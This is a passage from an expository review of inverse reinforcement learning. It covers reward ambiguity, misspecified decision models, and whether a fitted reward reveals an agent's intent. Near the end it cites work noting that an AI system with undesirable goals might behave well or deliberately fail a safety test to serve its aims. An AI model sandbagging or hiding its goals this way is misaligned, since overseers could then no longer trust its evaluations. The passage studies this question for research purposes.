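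These worst cases require rewards that grow without limit as the change in the environment shrinks. If the analyst has grounds to cap k, small changes in the environment have small effects. With a cap of 5, for example, moving the chance of wear from 50% to 49% changes the expected reward for a run by at most 0.1. But the cap, like any other assumption that narrows the set, has to come from outside the log.

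### Anchors and state-only rewards

Many IRL methods return a single reward because they implicitly restrict the set of possible rewards, usually by using a short list of features. The machine's two features, "runs while good" and "runs while worn", gave a unique answer because they set the reward for every repair to zero. An analyst who uses an anchor action makes the same assumption openly, so others can challenge it. Two analysts who disagreed by 1 about the reward for repairing a worn machine would get the second and third rewards in the table. Both would fit the log perfectly, but the disagreement would move the prediction for failing repairs from 39% to 52%. An anchor is therefore only as good as the outside evidence for its value. An error in its assumed reward is harmless if it is the same in every state, because it only adds a constant to the whole table.

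Another common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. This can rule out shaping, which usually makes the reward depend on the action, because different actions lead to different next states and so receive different amounts of γ E Φ(s'). Fu, Luo and Levine built adversarial IRL (AIRL) on this idea in 2018. They learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" and used it to train a second ant with two disabled legs, which had to find a new way of moving. The second ant learned to move with the state-only reward, but not with a reward that could also depend on actions.

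The experiment shows that a learned reward can still work after a large change in the agent's body, at least when the goal depends only on where the agent ends up. But according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, AIRL recovers the reward only under strong conditions, such as a true reward that depends on the state alone and actions whose outcomes are certain. The first condition fails if the operator minds the cost of a repair. For the machine, no state-only reward fits the log.

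A state-only reward can also remain ambiguous. Cao and colleagues point out that some environments move in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does, as when a worker alternates between day and night shifts. With γ = 0.5, adding 1 to the reward for each day shift and subtracting 2 from the reward for each night shift doesn't change the worker's behaviour. From the first day shift onwards, the discounted loss on the following night cancels each gain of 1. Observing the worker's choices therefore cannot reveal whether the worker prefers days to nights.

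### Watching the agent in more than one environment

The three rewards for the machine predict different behavior when repairs can fail, so observing an operator whose repairs do fail can distinguish them. If this operator runs 39% of worn machines, then −1.10 + 0.5D must equal −0.44. That makes D equal to 1.32 and selects the second reward, up to a constant added to every entry. As a check, the operator should then run 77% of good machines. Any other figure would mean that no single table r(s, a) fits both environments.

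Cao and colleagues prove the general result. Two environments determine the reward up to a constant if the equation

c(s) − γ₁ E₁ c(s') = d(s) − γ₂ E₂ d(s') for every state and action

has no solution except those in which c or d is constant. Here E₁ and E₂ are averages over next states in each environment. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition in terms of shaping: identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment gives the same result as shaping it with another in the second. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on the same condition for several experts who share a reward but face different dynamics or discount rates. For the machine, watching a more patient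 operator would also be enough, though it is hard to find two people who differ in patience and in nothing else.

The condition can hold without being of practical use. Suppose the second environment differs only in that a good machine wears out 49% of the time instead of 50%. The condition holds, but the second reward predicts that the operator will run 80.09% of good machines, and the third predicts 80.15%. Telling the two rewards apart would take more than a million observed decisions. With failing repairs, about 70 decisions about worn machines would be enough. Cao and colleagues therefore warn that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies and dynamics do not produce large errors in the reward.

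A deadline can take the place of a second environment. At the last step of a job, there is nothing to gain afterwards, so the operator's log-odds equal the difference in immediate rewards. The operator would run 39% of worn machines at that point under the second reward and 52% under the third. Choices one step earlier then show how much more a good machine is worth than a worn one. Cao and colleagues prove that a reward that is the same at every step can be identified up to a constant if the end date and final reward are known and the agent's actions vary its path enough. Two-step jobs that start with a good machine satisfy these conditions, but the analyst has to watch many such jobs and know how many steps remain in each.

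Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which environments to choose when each demonstration is hard to collect. Their method uses the Hessian from the feature-matching section, which measures how strongly behaviour in an environment responds to changes in the weights. It first cycles through the available environments, then repeatedly picks the one that can add the most information about the reward, given the data so far. They prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from directions of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, so more data from those environments doesn't reduce it.

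In their main test, each randomly generated environment had 20 states and five actions, and the analyst could use ten of them. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues measured the largest loss over 1,000 environments that had played no part in the fit. In one version of the test, the ten training environments all differed from one another to a similar degree, and in the other some were much more unusual than others:

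| Method | Largest loss × 100, evenly varied | Largest loss × 100, unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Reward from all ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward from actively chosen environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward fitted in one environment did worse in new ones than a plain copy of the policy. This counts against a common argument for IRL, that a reward carries over to new conditions better than the behaviour it was inferred from. The reward did better than the copied policy only when it was fitted in several environments. Actively choosing those environments helped little when the available ones were evenly varied and much more when they were not. These results are for a version that skips the initial cycle and did slightly better than the full method.

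Villin and colleagues also tried 100 random mazes with three possible goals. Active choice needed 20 demonstrations to match the accuracy that taking turns reached with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding.

The experts in these tests followed softmax choice exactly, with a known noise level, and the analyst knew all the dynamics. The approach suits a robotics laboratory or a driving simulator, where the environment is easy to change, but Rust could not have changed the Madison buses in this way. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives finite-sample guarantees for an analyst with only one environment and one particular target. These guarantees require the original data to cover the states and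 actions that matter in the target.

These results all assume that the reward depends on the state and the action and is the same in every environment. The assumption fails if the operator finds failed repairs frustrating, because the frustration would lower the reward for a repair only in the second environment. The analyst would mistake this lower reward for information about the first environment.

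### Reporting the whole set

An analyst without a second environment or a credible anchor can report every reward that fits. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several imperfect agents who share a goal, without assuming how the agents make mistakes. The analyst specifies only an upper bound on how far each agent's total reward could fall short of the best possible, which gives linear constraints on the reward. The feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy every agent's constraints.

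The operator in the earlier example always runs good machines and repairs worn ones, and repairs are worth zero. If x is the reward for running a good machine, the reward y for running a worn one could be anything below 0.4x. We now add an apprentice who runs the machine whatever its state, and assume that this loses at most 0.2 compared with the best plan when the machine starts out good. The loss can be that small only if running worn machines isn't too bad, so y must be at least 0.4x − 0.3. If x is 1, y now lies between 0.1 and 0.4, where before it had no lower limit. The bound on the apprentice's loss provides this lower limit, which a second perfect operator would not.

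Kim and colleagues prove that adding an agent never enlarges the feasible set. The set shrinks when the new agent spends enough time, relative to its stated shortfall, on states and actions that the others never tried. They also construct cases in which maximum entropy and ranking-based methods choose a reward that is wrong by a fixed amount, no matter how accurate the feasible set is. The method requires each agent's stated limit to be at least as large as its actual loss. If the apprentice loses 0.5, a limit of 0.2 can exclude the true reward.

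Some useless rewards, such as a constant reward, satisfy every constraint no matter how many agents are observed. A solver that picks an arbitrary member of the set of compatible rewards may return one of them, so Kim and colleagues add strategies for choosing a representative. Lazzati and Metelli suggest a related approach, which is to take the centre of the set. This gives a definite answer, but choosing the centre is a convention, and the data support it no more than any other member.

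For predictions, the analyst can report the range instead of choosing a representative. In the example of the softmax operator and the failing repairs, the log-odds of running a worn machine are −1.10 + 0.5D. An analyst who is confident only that a good machine was worth between 0 and 3 more than a worn one can predict that the operator will run between 25% and 60% of worn machines. With no limits on D, the range is 0% to 100%.

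## Errors from assuming the wrong decision rule

The previous section showed that many rewards can fit the same log even when the analyst knows how the operator turns rewards into choices. If the analyst resolves that ambiguity by correctly setting the reward for every repair to zero, the log determines the remaining rewards, provided the operator follows the assumed softmax rule. If the operator follows some other rule, the fit produces a definite but wrong reward, perhaps with a narrow confidence interval, and more data of the same kind doesn't correct it. The analyst often can't detect the error from the log either, because a full reward table can fit almost any policy.

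Some misspecification of the decision rule is unavoidable when the agents are human. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. An analyst can at most hope that a nearly correct rule gives a nearly correct reward.

### Which mistakes are harmless

Let f be the rule that the analyst assumes and g the rule that the agent follows. Each turns a reward function into a policy. The analyst observes g(R), where R is the agent's true reward, and looks for a reward R' with f(R') = g(R). Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when R' and R are sure to be equivalent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced equivalence with a distance. In their definition,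 f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if

1. R' and R are at most ε apart whenever f(R') = g(R),
2. two rewards that give the same policy under f are also at most ε apart,
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce,
4. f and g are different rules.

The distance can be STARC, the measure from the previous section that runs from 0 to 1. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

Assuming the wrong noise level changes only the scale of the fitted reward, so the reward still ranks policies the same way. This holds for both softmax models, provided that the noise level is the same in every state. Skalse and Abate prove that no other mistake about these models is guaranteed to preserve the whole ranking.

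The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates many more errors in the assumed decision rule if the analyst only needs the inferred reward to give the right optimal policies. In that case, it works for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The maximum causal entropy model lacks this guarantee, because an agent that values entropy may often take an action that isn't the best. A model that assumes exact optimality tolerates no such errors.

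In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward isn't guaranteed to give policies similar to those of the true reward. However small the error in the discount factor, no bound ε below 0.5 holds for any of the three standard models, as long as actions affect the next state. In 2022, they had supposed that a slightly wrong value would still give a reward with similar policies.

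A commuter can go straight home, which is worth 0, or stop at a café first. Stopping brings a reward of u on the way to the café and v on the way home, so it is worth u + γv, where the discount factor γ is 0.9. The commuter stops 73% of the time, so the log-odds of stopping are 1, and the true rewards therefore satisfy u + 0.9v = 1.

An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.8 looks for rewards with u + 0.8v = 1. Both u = 1, v = 0 and u = 17, v = −20 satisfy this equation. The first pair is harmless, but with the second, the stop is worth 17 − 18 = −1 at the commuter's real discount factor of 0.9, so going straight home becomes the better choice under the fitted reward. Even if the analyst assumes 0.89, any solution with v below −100 has the same effect. The large opposing rewards are potential shaping that cancels only at the assumed discount factor.

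The same theorem holds for the dynamics, with S'-redistribution in place of shaping. Skalse and Abate also show that a small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preferences. For example, an operator who runs every machine 51% of the time has almost the same policy as one who runs every machine 49%, but the opposite reward. Requiring rewards to be large doesn't exclude such cases, because shaping can make a reward large without changing the choices.

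These are worst cases over all possible rewards. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of rewards may avoid them, if the set still contains the true reward. In the machine example, the anchor restricts the set. Assuming a discount factor of 0.51 instead of 0.5 changes the fitted rewards for running only slightly, from 1.717 and −0.438 to 1.723 and −0.425. With a credible anchor, small errors in the discount factor are therefore tolerable here, and the larger errors that are common in practice are the greater concern.

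### One log, eight operators

In each row of the table below, the operator runs good machines 80% of the time and worn ones 25% of the time, and a repair is worth zero. An analyst who assumes maximum causal entropy, a discount factor of 0.5 and the observed dynamics therefore reports the same rewards for every row, 1.72 for running a good machine and −0.44 for running a worn one. The columns give each operator's true rewards.

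| How the operator really chooses | Running a good machine | Running a worn machine |
|---|---|---|
| As the analyst assumes | 1.72 | −0.44 |
| Considers only the present step | 1.39 | −1.10 |
| Has a discount factor of 0.9 | 1.98 | 0.09 |
| Gives the present extra weight | 1.54 | −0.78 |
| Believes that half of repairs to worn machines fail | 1.83 | −0.66 |
| Repeats its last action out of habit on one step in five | 2.76 | −1.59 |
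| Cannot repair on one step in five | 1.55 | −1.80 |
| Hears whether a worn machine rattles | 1.71 | 0.44 if quiet, −2.30 if rattling |

A short-sighted operator repairs worn machines only because it dislikes running them. The analyst attributes the repairs partly to foresight and so understates the dislike. With a more patient operator, the analyst makes the opposite error, reporting a dislike of running worn machines when the operator slightly likes it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a grid world in which a short-sighted walker heads for a small nearby reward because a larger one is beyond its planning horizon. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

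Hyperbolic discounting makes people change their minds as time passes. Many would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days some of them take the $100 at once. Similarly, the fourth operator in the table halves all later rewards on top of its ordinary discounting, and wrongly expects to stop doing so at the next step. It therefore puts off repairs that it means to make soon, and the analyst mistakes the delay for tolerance of worn machines.

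Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulated a planner that, like some people, foresees its own temptations. It took a longer and more dangerous path to avoid passing a small reward that would have delayed it. An analyst who assumed exponential discounting could conclude that the planner disliked the place that tempted it.

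Ignoring a person's false beliefs also distorts the inferred reward. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If the analyst assumes that the student knew how long the work would take, the best explanation is that the student wanted to lose sleep and be late. An analyst who corrects for the wrong bias, such as hyperbolic discounting, may instead infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

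Habits make frequent actions look valuable. Kim and colleagues note that likelihood methods tend to give higher rewards to whatever the agent does often, even when it isn't optimal. Worn machines always come straight from a run, so the habit of repeating the last action favours running them again. When the operator in the table thinks about its choice, it runs only 6% of worn machines. An analyst could detect this habit from a log in its original order, because the operator runs 92% of good machines after a run but 72% after a repair.

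Another large error comes from assuming that the operator had an option that wasn't there. If the mechanic is away on one step in five, the operator has to run its machine on those steps, however worn it is. An analyst who counts these forced runs as choices understates the operator's dislike of running worn machines by a factor of four. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such mistakes in 2020 and found, according to Skalse and Abate, that the consequences can be catastrophic.

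The last operator uses information that is not in the log. Half of all worn machines, chosen at random, rattle, and the operator runs 45% of the quiet ones and 5% of the rattling ones. The fitted value of −0.44 describes neither group. Rust's model includes private shocks to represent such information, but the standard version gives them the same distribution in every state, whereas only worn machines rattle. As with a missing reward feature, the error can be fixed by recording the variable, in this case whether the machine rattles.

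All eight operators would do best to run good machines and repair worn ones, and maximizing the fitted reward leads to the same policy. The errors matter when someone relies on the size of a reward, for example to decide whether a second mechanic would be worth the wages.

### Tests with simulated people

Chan and colleagues measured how much error comes from assuming the wrong decision rule. They simulated people because a real person's true reward is unknown, so estimates of it can't be checked. Their main test used 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 possible reward functions. The simulated people planned with one of eight biases, including short-sightedness, over-optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control.

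The analyst saw up to 30 steps and calculated the exact probability of each of the 64 rewards. The score was the average negative log-probability of the true reward, so lower is better, and assigning all 64 equal probability scores log 64, or 4.16. When the analyst wrongly assumed Boltzmann-rational choice, the score could be worse than if it had ignored the data. A wrong model can make the analyst confident in the wrong rewards, and after 30 steps it may have almost ruled out the true one.

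Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often worked much better than assuming Boltzmann behavior. Even confusing two models of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, caused smaller errors than ignoring short-sightedness. An analyst may therefore not need a precise psychological model, which would be hard to get.

Chan and colleagues also found that bias can help an analyst who models it correctly. Seven of the eight kinds of bias, each at its most favourable strength, led to better estimates than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four, so the analyst learned almost nothing and scored 1.383, against 1.386 for an even guess. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if the reward gave speed enough weight,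 and merged otherwise, which improved the score to 0.690. To get this benefit, the analyst must know the planning horizon, which would have to be estimated for real drivers.

Human data can show that a decision rule predicts choices badly. Skalse and Abate cite Orsini and colleagues (2021), who found detectable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. But measuring the resulting error in the estimated reward requires other evidence of what the people wanted.

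### Inferring the decision rule and the reward together

An analyst who distrusts every particular rule might try to learn the rule from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this fails even if the analyst prefers simple explanations. They call the decision rule a planner, a function p that turns any reward R into a policy. Their argument has seven steps:

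1. Unlimited observation reveals the agent's policy π. All the analyst then knows about the planner and the reward is that p(R) = π.
2. For every reward, some planner satisfies this equation. One example is a planner that outputs π whatever the reward is. The policy therefore rules out no reward at all.
3. The usual way out is Occam's razor: choose the simplest pair, meaning the pair with the shortest description as a computer program.
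4. No pair can be much simpler than π, because applying p to R produces π.
5. Some degenerate pairs are barely more complex than π. One combines the planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that takes the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else.
6. If the pair (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where −p treats each reward as p would treat its negative. An agent that perfectly maximises R behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimises −R, and two minus signs add almost nothing to the program.
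7. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to describe the agent's biases in detail.

If all seven steps hold, a preference for simplicity favours a degenerate pair of decision rule and reward over the reasonable pair, and it can't distinguish the reasonable reward from its exact opposite. Acting on the result could lead to a large loss, because for any policy an assistant follows, some reward that fits the observations makes its loss at least half the largest possible.

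Watching the agent in more environments doesn't solve this problem, since the negated planner-reward pair fits its behavior in all of them. The problem also remains if the agent really is pursuing a goal. The shortest program for π may then contain a real planner and reward, but the analyst can still label the whole program a planner that ignores its input.

The comparisons of length are open to challenge because they depend on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the reasonable pair takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages, but there is no agreed definition of those. Step 7 is also open to challenge because it is a conjecture. They support it with the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for goods. The effect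 seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full description of the planner would have to include every such detail. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. Even if step 7 is false, step 6 is enough to show that simplicity alone isn't enough to determine what the agent wants.

### Assumptions that make the problem solvable

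Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

A weak assumption, such as that the agent does better by its own reward than it would by choosing at random, can exclude the negated reward. Softmax choice satisfies this assumption because it makes better actions more likely. The limit that Kim and colleagues place on each agent's shortfall also excludes the negated reward if it is tight enough. Neither assumption excludes a reward that favors whatever the agent does, such as log π.

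Shah and colleagues tested two methods of inferring rewards, both using a neural network as the planner, which took a map and a reward and produced a policy. Both methods assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. The first trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then held it fixed and inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The second had no known rewards and also assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behavior.

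The demonstrators were 12 simulated planners on 14 × 14 grids: an optimal one, five biased ones, and a noisy version of each. To score an inferred reward, Shah and colleagues planned optimally with it and measured how much true reward this earned, as a share of the maximum. They also tested how well each fitted model predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved. The last two columns are for a noisy planner with hyperbolic discounting who doesn't foresee changes of mind:

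| Method | True reward earned, average of all 12 | True reward earned, noisy hyperbolic planner | Actions predicted correctly, noisy hyperbolic planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal planner | 67.0% | 52.8% | 56.6% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational planner | 79.7% | 77.3% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 98.5% | 60.4% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
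| Learn both, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 68.5% |

Known rewards helped most with the hyperbolic planner, whose bias neither standard assumption describes. In the last row, where nothing constrained the planner to behave sensibly, the fit predicted actions better than any other method but produced a worthless reward, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Predicting an agent's choices in a new maze therefore does not prove that the inferred reward is right.

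Learning the planner also introduced error. When the demonstrator was optimal, rewards inferred with an exact planning algorithm earned 98.1% of the maximum, against 86.9% for those inferred with the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues judged that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, and recommended combining known human biases with learning until neural planners improved.

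For real people, the tasks with known rewards could be games with stated payoffs. The method then depends on people planning at work or while driving as they do in the games. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

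## Whether a fitted reward is evidence of intent

A manager can use an operator's fitted reward to forecast next month's repairs without asking whether the operator wants anything, but has to know why the operator repairs machines to judge whether the operator would welcome self-repairing ones. Skalse and Abate draw the same distinction for IRL in general. They say that a reward used for imitation need not match the demonstrator's intentions if it helps the imitation, but a reward used to understand an agent must match that agent's intentions.

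Here, intent means a goal that the agent represents and that explains its choices. An agent represents a goal if something inside it stands for the outcome. The goal explains the agent's choices if they would change were that inner state different or the outcome already settled. This definition does not require consciousness. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) defines agency in a similarly functional way. It adopts Kenton and colleagues' idea that an agent is a system that would change its policy if it knew that its actions affected the world differently.

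A reward can summarise behaviour without being anyone's goal, as log π does. The reward used to train an artificial agent can also differ from what the agent ends up pursuing. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses an agent trained to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end as before. Agents trained with coins in many places went for the coin.

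An agent also does not intend everything it causes. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He knew that the car would burn, but he would have lit the fire even if the car had not been there. Both outcomes occur together in a log of Bob's actions, so a reward for burning cars would fit the log as well as a reward for insurance money.

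### The argument in four premises

The step from a fitted reward to an intention can be set out as an argument:

1. The reward fits the agent's choices.
2. No rival reward fits as well.
3. The behavioural model is right.
4. The reward has a counterpart in what drives the agent.

If all four conditions hold, the agent intends what the reward favours. Showing that no rival reward fits requires an anchor, several environments or some other outside assumption, and no simple behavioural model is quite right for people. Even if the analyst has dealt with both problems, the fit and the counterpart still need support.

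A fit is evidence only to the extent that it could have failed. A full reward table could hardly fail, so the analyst learns nothing from its success. Suppose that the machine has 1,000 levels of wear and that the reward has two weights, one for running the machine and one multiplied by the level of wear. The log now contains 1,000 running rates, and the two weights can reproduce them only if the rates lie close to a particular curve. If they do, the analyst has learned something about the operator, but so far only that its behaviour has a short description.

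The last premise concerns what produces the behaviour. Three simple systems show how it can come apart from the fit.

### A thermostat, a coin and a lookup table

A thermostat turns the heating on below 20°C and off above it. A reward that falls with the distance from 20°C fits its log well. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) places the thermostat "on the knife edge", because the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" and the rule "if it is colder than the setting, heat" are about equally short. The position of the thermostat's dial is an inner state that represents a temperature, and turning the dial changes what the thermostat does. But if an electrician connects its output to an air conditioner by mistake, it will switch on the cooling on a cold day and leave it on, however cold the room gets. The thermostat has a target but cannot work out which action serves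 it, so the goal explains how electricians usually wire the thermostat better than it explains the thermostat's actions.

The second system flips a coin to decide whether to run or repair the machine. A reward of zero everywhere fits it perfectly under maximum causal entropy, because the model predicts random choice when there is no reward. Taken literally, the model describes the coin as an agent whose only aim is to be unpredictable and that achieves this optimally, but nothing in the coin corresponds to such an aim.

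The third system is a lookup table. An engineer lets a planner run the machine, records the probability that the planner takes each action in each state, and builds a device that picks actions with those probabilities. The planner and the table produce the same distribution of transitions, so any method that estimates rewards from transitions returns the same answer for both. The table stores only the probabilities, although the planner's goal explains their values.

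A planner and a lookup table that behave identically in one environment can behave differently in another. If repairs stop working on worn machines, a planner with the reward that sets every repair to zero runs 39% of worn machines instead of 25%, while the table still runs 25%. An analyst who observed the table in both environments and fitted a single reward would get log π, the log of the table's action probabilities, plus a constant. The only goal this reward identifies is to do whatever the table does, which is not a goal in any useful sense.

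### Reasons to infer a goal anyway

The compactness of a fitted reward is one reason to treat it as evidence of intent. If two weights and a planner reproduce 1,000 running rates, it would be odd for the operator to have chosen those rates without weighing wear against output. A lookup table for states with 30 yes-or-no properties would also need about a billion entries, so a small system that chooses well in all those states must be computing its choices.

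A system can be well described by a goal and still compute nothing that involves that goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even without searching ahead. "It wants to win" is a far shorter description of the network than a list of its weights. The short description works because training selected the weights for winning, and it would work whether or not anything in the network represents a won game. Both selection and copying, as with the lookup table, can make behaviour look purposeful. Simplicity is also weak evidence of intent because, as Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out, a planner that ignores its reward can be simpler than the true planner and reward together.

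Correct predictions in new conditions are better evidence of intent, because there is no reason to expect a stored habit to change as goal-directed behavior would. Economists rely on such predictions. In the Danish study of car taxes that Rawat and Rust cite, the estimated model predicted that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would increase revenue, cut carbon emissions and leave most citizens better off. The revenue and emissions forecasts require only that the reward predict choices, but the welfare forecast also requires it to track something that matters to the drivers, so the last premise has practical consequences here.

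A larger lookup table, with separate entries for each environment, could pass any fixed list of tests, but it would have to grow with the list. If a tester can make 20 independent changes to an environment, there are over a million combinations, and a system that adapts correctly to randomly chosen combinations is unlikely to have stored them all. A more serious difficulty is that a reward fitted in one environment can fail such tests, as it did for Villin and colleagues. The failure may mean that the agent has no goal or that the analyst chose the wrong one of the many rewards that fit.

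A third defence denies that the last premise requires anything extra. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises his view as saying that ascribing goals to a system is justified when this helps to predict its behaviour. Economists can reach a similar position through revealed preference, to which Skalse and Abate compare IRL, if they take a preference to be nothing more than a pattern in choices. On either view, once a reward predicts well, there is no further fact about whether the agent "really" has the goal.

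The lookup table seems to refute this, since it produces the same record as the planner but has none of its aims. But a defender of the stance can reply that prediction includes what a system would do if repairs failed, and the two systems would then behave differently. The three rewards that fit the machine's log are harder for the defender to explain, because they imply different things about whether the operator likes repairing worn machines. The defender can again point to behaviour in other environments, or accept that some questions about what an agent wants have no answer.

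The stance is therefore hard to refute, but anyone who holds it still needs evidence about behaviour that has not yet been observed. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that a system with undesirable goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, while this served its purposes. Someone who thinks that goals are only patterns in behaviour would still have to predict what such a system would do later, and its record so far would be a poor guide. Evidence about its internal workings would help with that prediction, whatever one's philosophy of mind.

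### Guaranteeing the outcome

Changing the environment is most informative when the change separates an outcome from the action that usually brings it about. Ward and colleagues build a definition of intention on this. Roughly, an agent that follows policy π intends an outcome if, for some alternative policy π̂,

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with the outcome guaranteed.

The outcome was then the reason for preferring π. An agent may act for several reasons at once, so the definition allows a set of outcomes to be guaranteed together, but the set must contain nothing unnecessary. This excludes side effects, such as the destruction of Alice's car when Bob burns the garage for the insurance money. Bob would have no reason to burn the garage if the insurer paid him anyway, but he would have as much reason as before if the car were guaranteed to be destroyed.

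This definition requires knowledge of the agent's utility and beliefs. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which fixes the outcome and checks whether the policy changes. To apply this test, the manager could hire a night crew that makes every worn machine good by the next step, whatever the operator does. If the operator had been repairing worn machines only for the pleasure of repairing, as log π implies, it would still run 25% of them. With either of the other two rewards, it would run more of them, as it would if repairs failed, because only the immediate rewards would matter. If the operator knows about the night crew and the share of worn machines it runs rises and stays higher, that is evidence that it had been repairing partly to have a good machine afterwards.

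Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree if the agent would choose optimally under every such intervention and departs from its usual policy only for a strictly higher utility. In practice, the observer and the agent must also have the same model of the situation. Few real agents meet these conditions, and a softmax operator doesn't meet them exactly. When they aren't met, the behavioural definition can attribute intentions to almost anything that responds to interventions.

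Ward and colleagues' tests of the language model GPT-4 illustrate the problem. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, it had intended the user to get help, which is plausible. In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. By the same definition, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

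More generally, a system could pass these tests without having a goal, by applying a fixed rule to a different input. A thermostat switches off when someone else keeps the room warm, but it is applying the same rule to a different reading. The interventions on GPT-4 were sentences added to its input, so a fixed rule from inputs to outputs could pass those tests too. The tests are stronger when the added information is new to the system and calls for a response it is unlikely to have learned separately.

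Arghal and colleagues cite a result by Amin and Singh that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the experimenter can design the environments. The result assumes that the agent sees everything, maximises utility and generalises perfectly, which Arghal and colleagues consider unlikely for language models. They also cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that differences between an agent's picture of the world and the world itself strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals from its behaviour.

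### Comparing the goal with other explanations

Instead of asking how well a goal explains the behaviour, one can ask whether it does so better than an explanation without goals. Orseau and colleagues compare two families of models. An "agent" pursues one of several possible goals and takes the best action for it most of the time. A "device" reacts directly to its input. Both families start with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then gives

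P(agent | log) = P(log | agents) / [ P(log | agents) + P(log | devices) ].

Each likelihood on the right is an average over all the models in its family. A family that could explain any log must spread its probability over many possible logs, so the observed log has low probability under it.

The test used a small grid world with four coloured balloons as possible goals. The devices could respond only to the square in front of them and their own last move. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each path, so a lower value means a better fit. A difference of 2.3 makes one family ten times as probable as the other.

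| Path | Devices | Agents | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

In the fifth row, the agent model allows the goal to change occasionally. Without those changes, its score is 92.1, worse than the devices', so an agent whose goal changes can appear to have no goal when the model assumes a fixed one.

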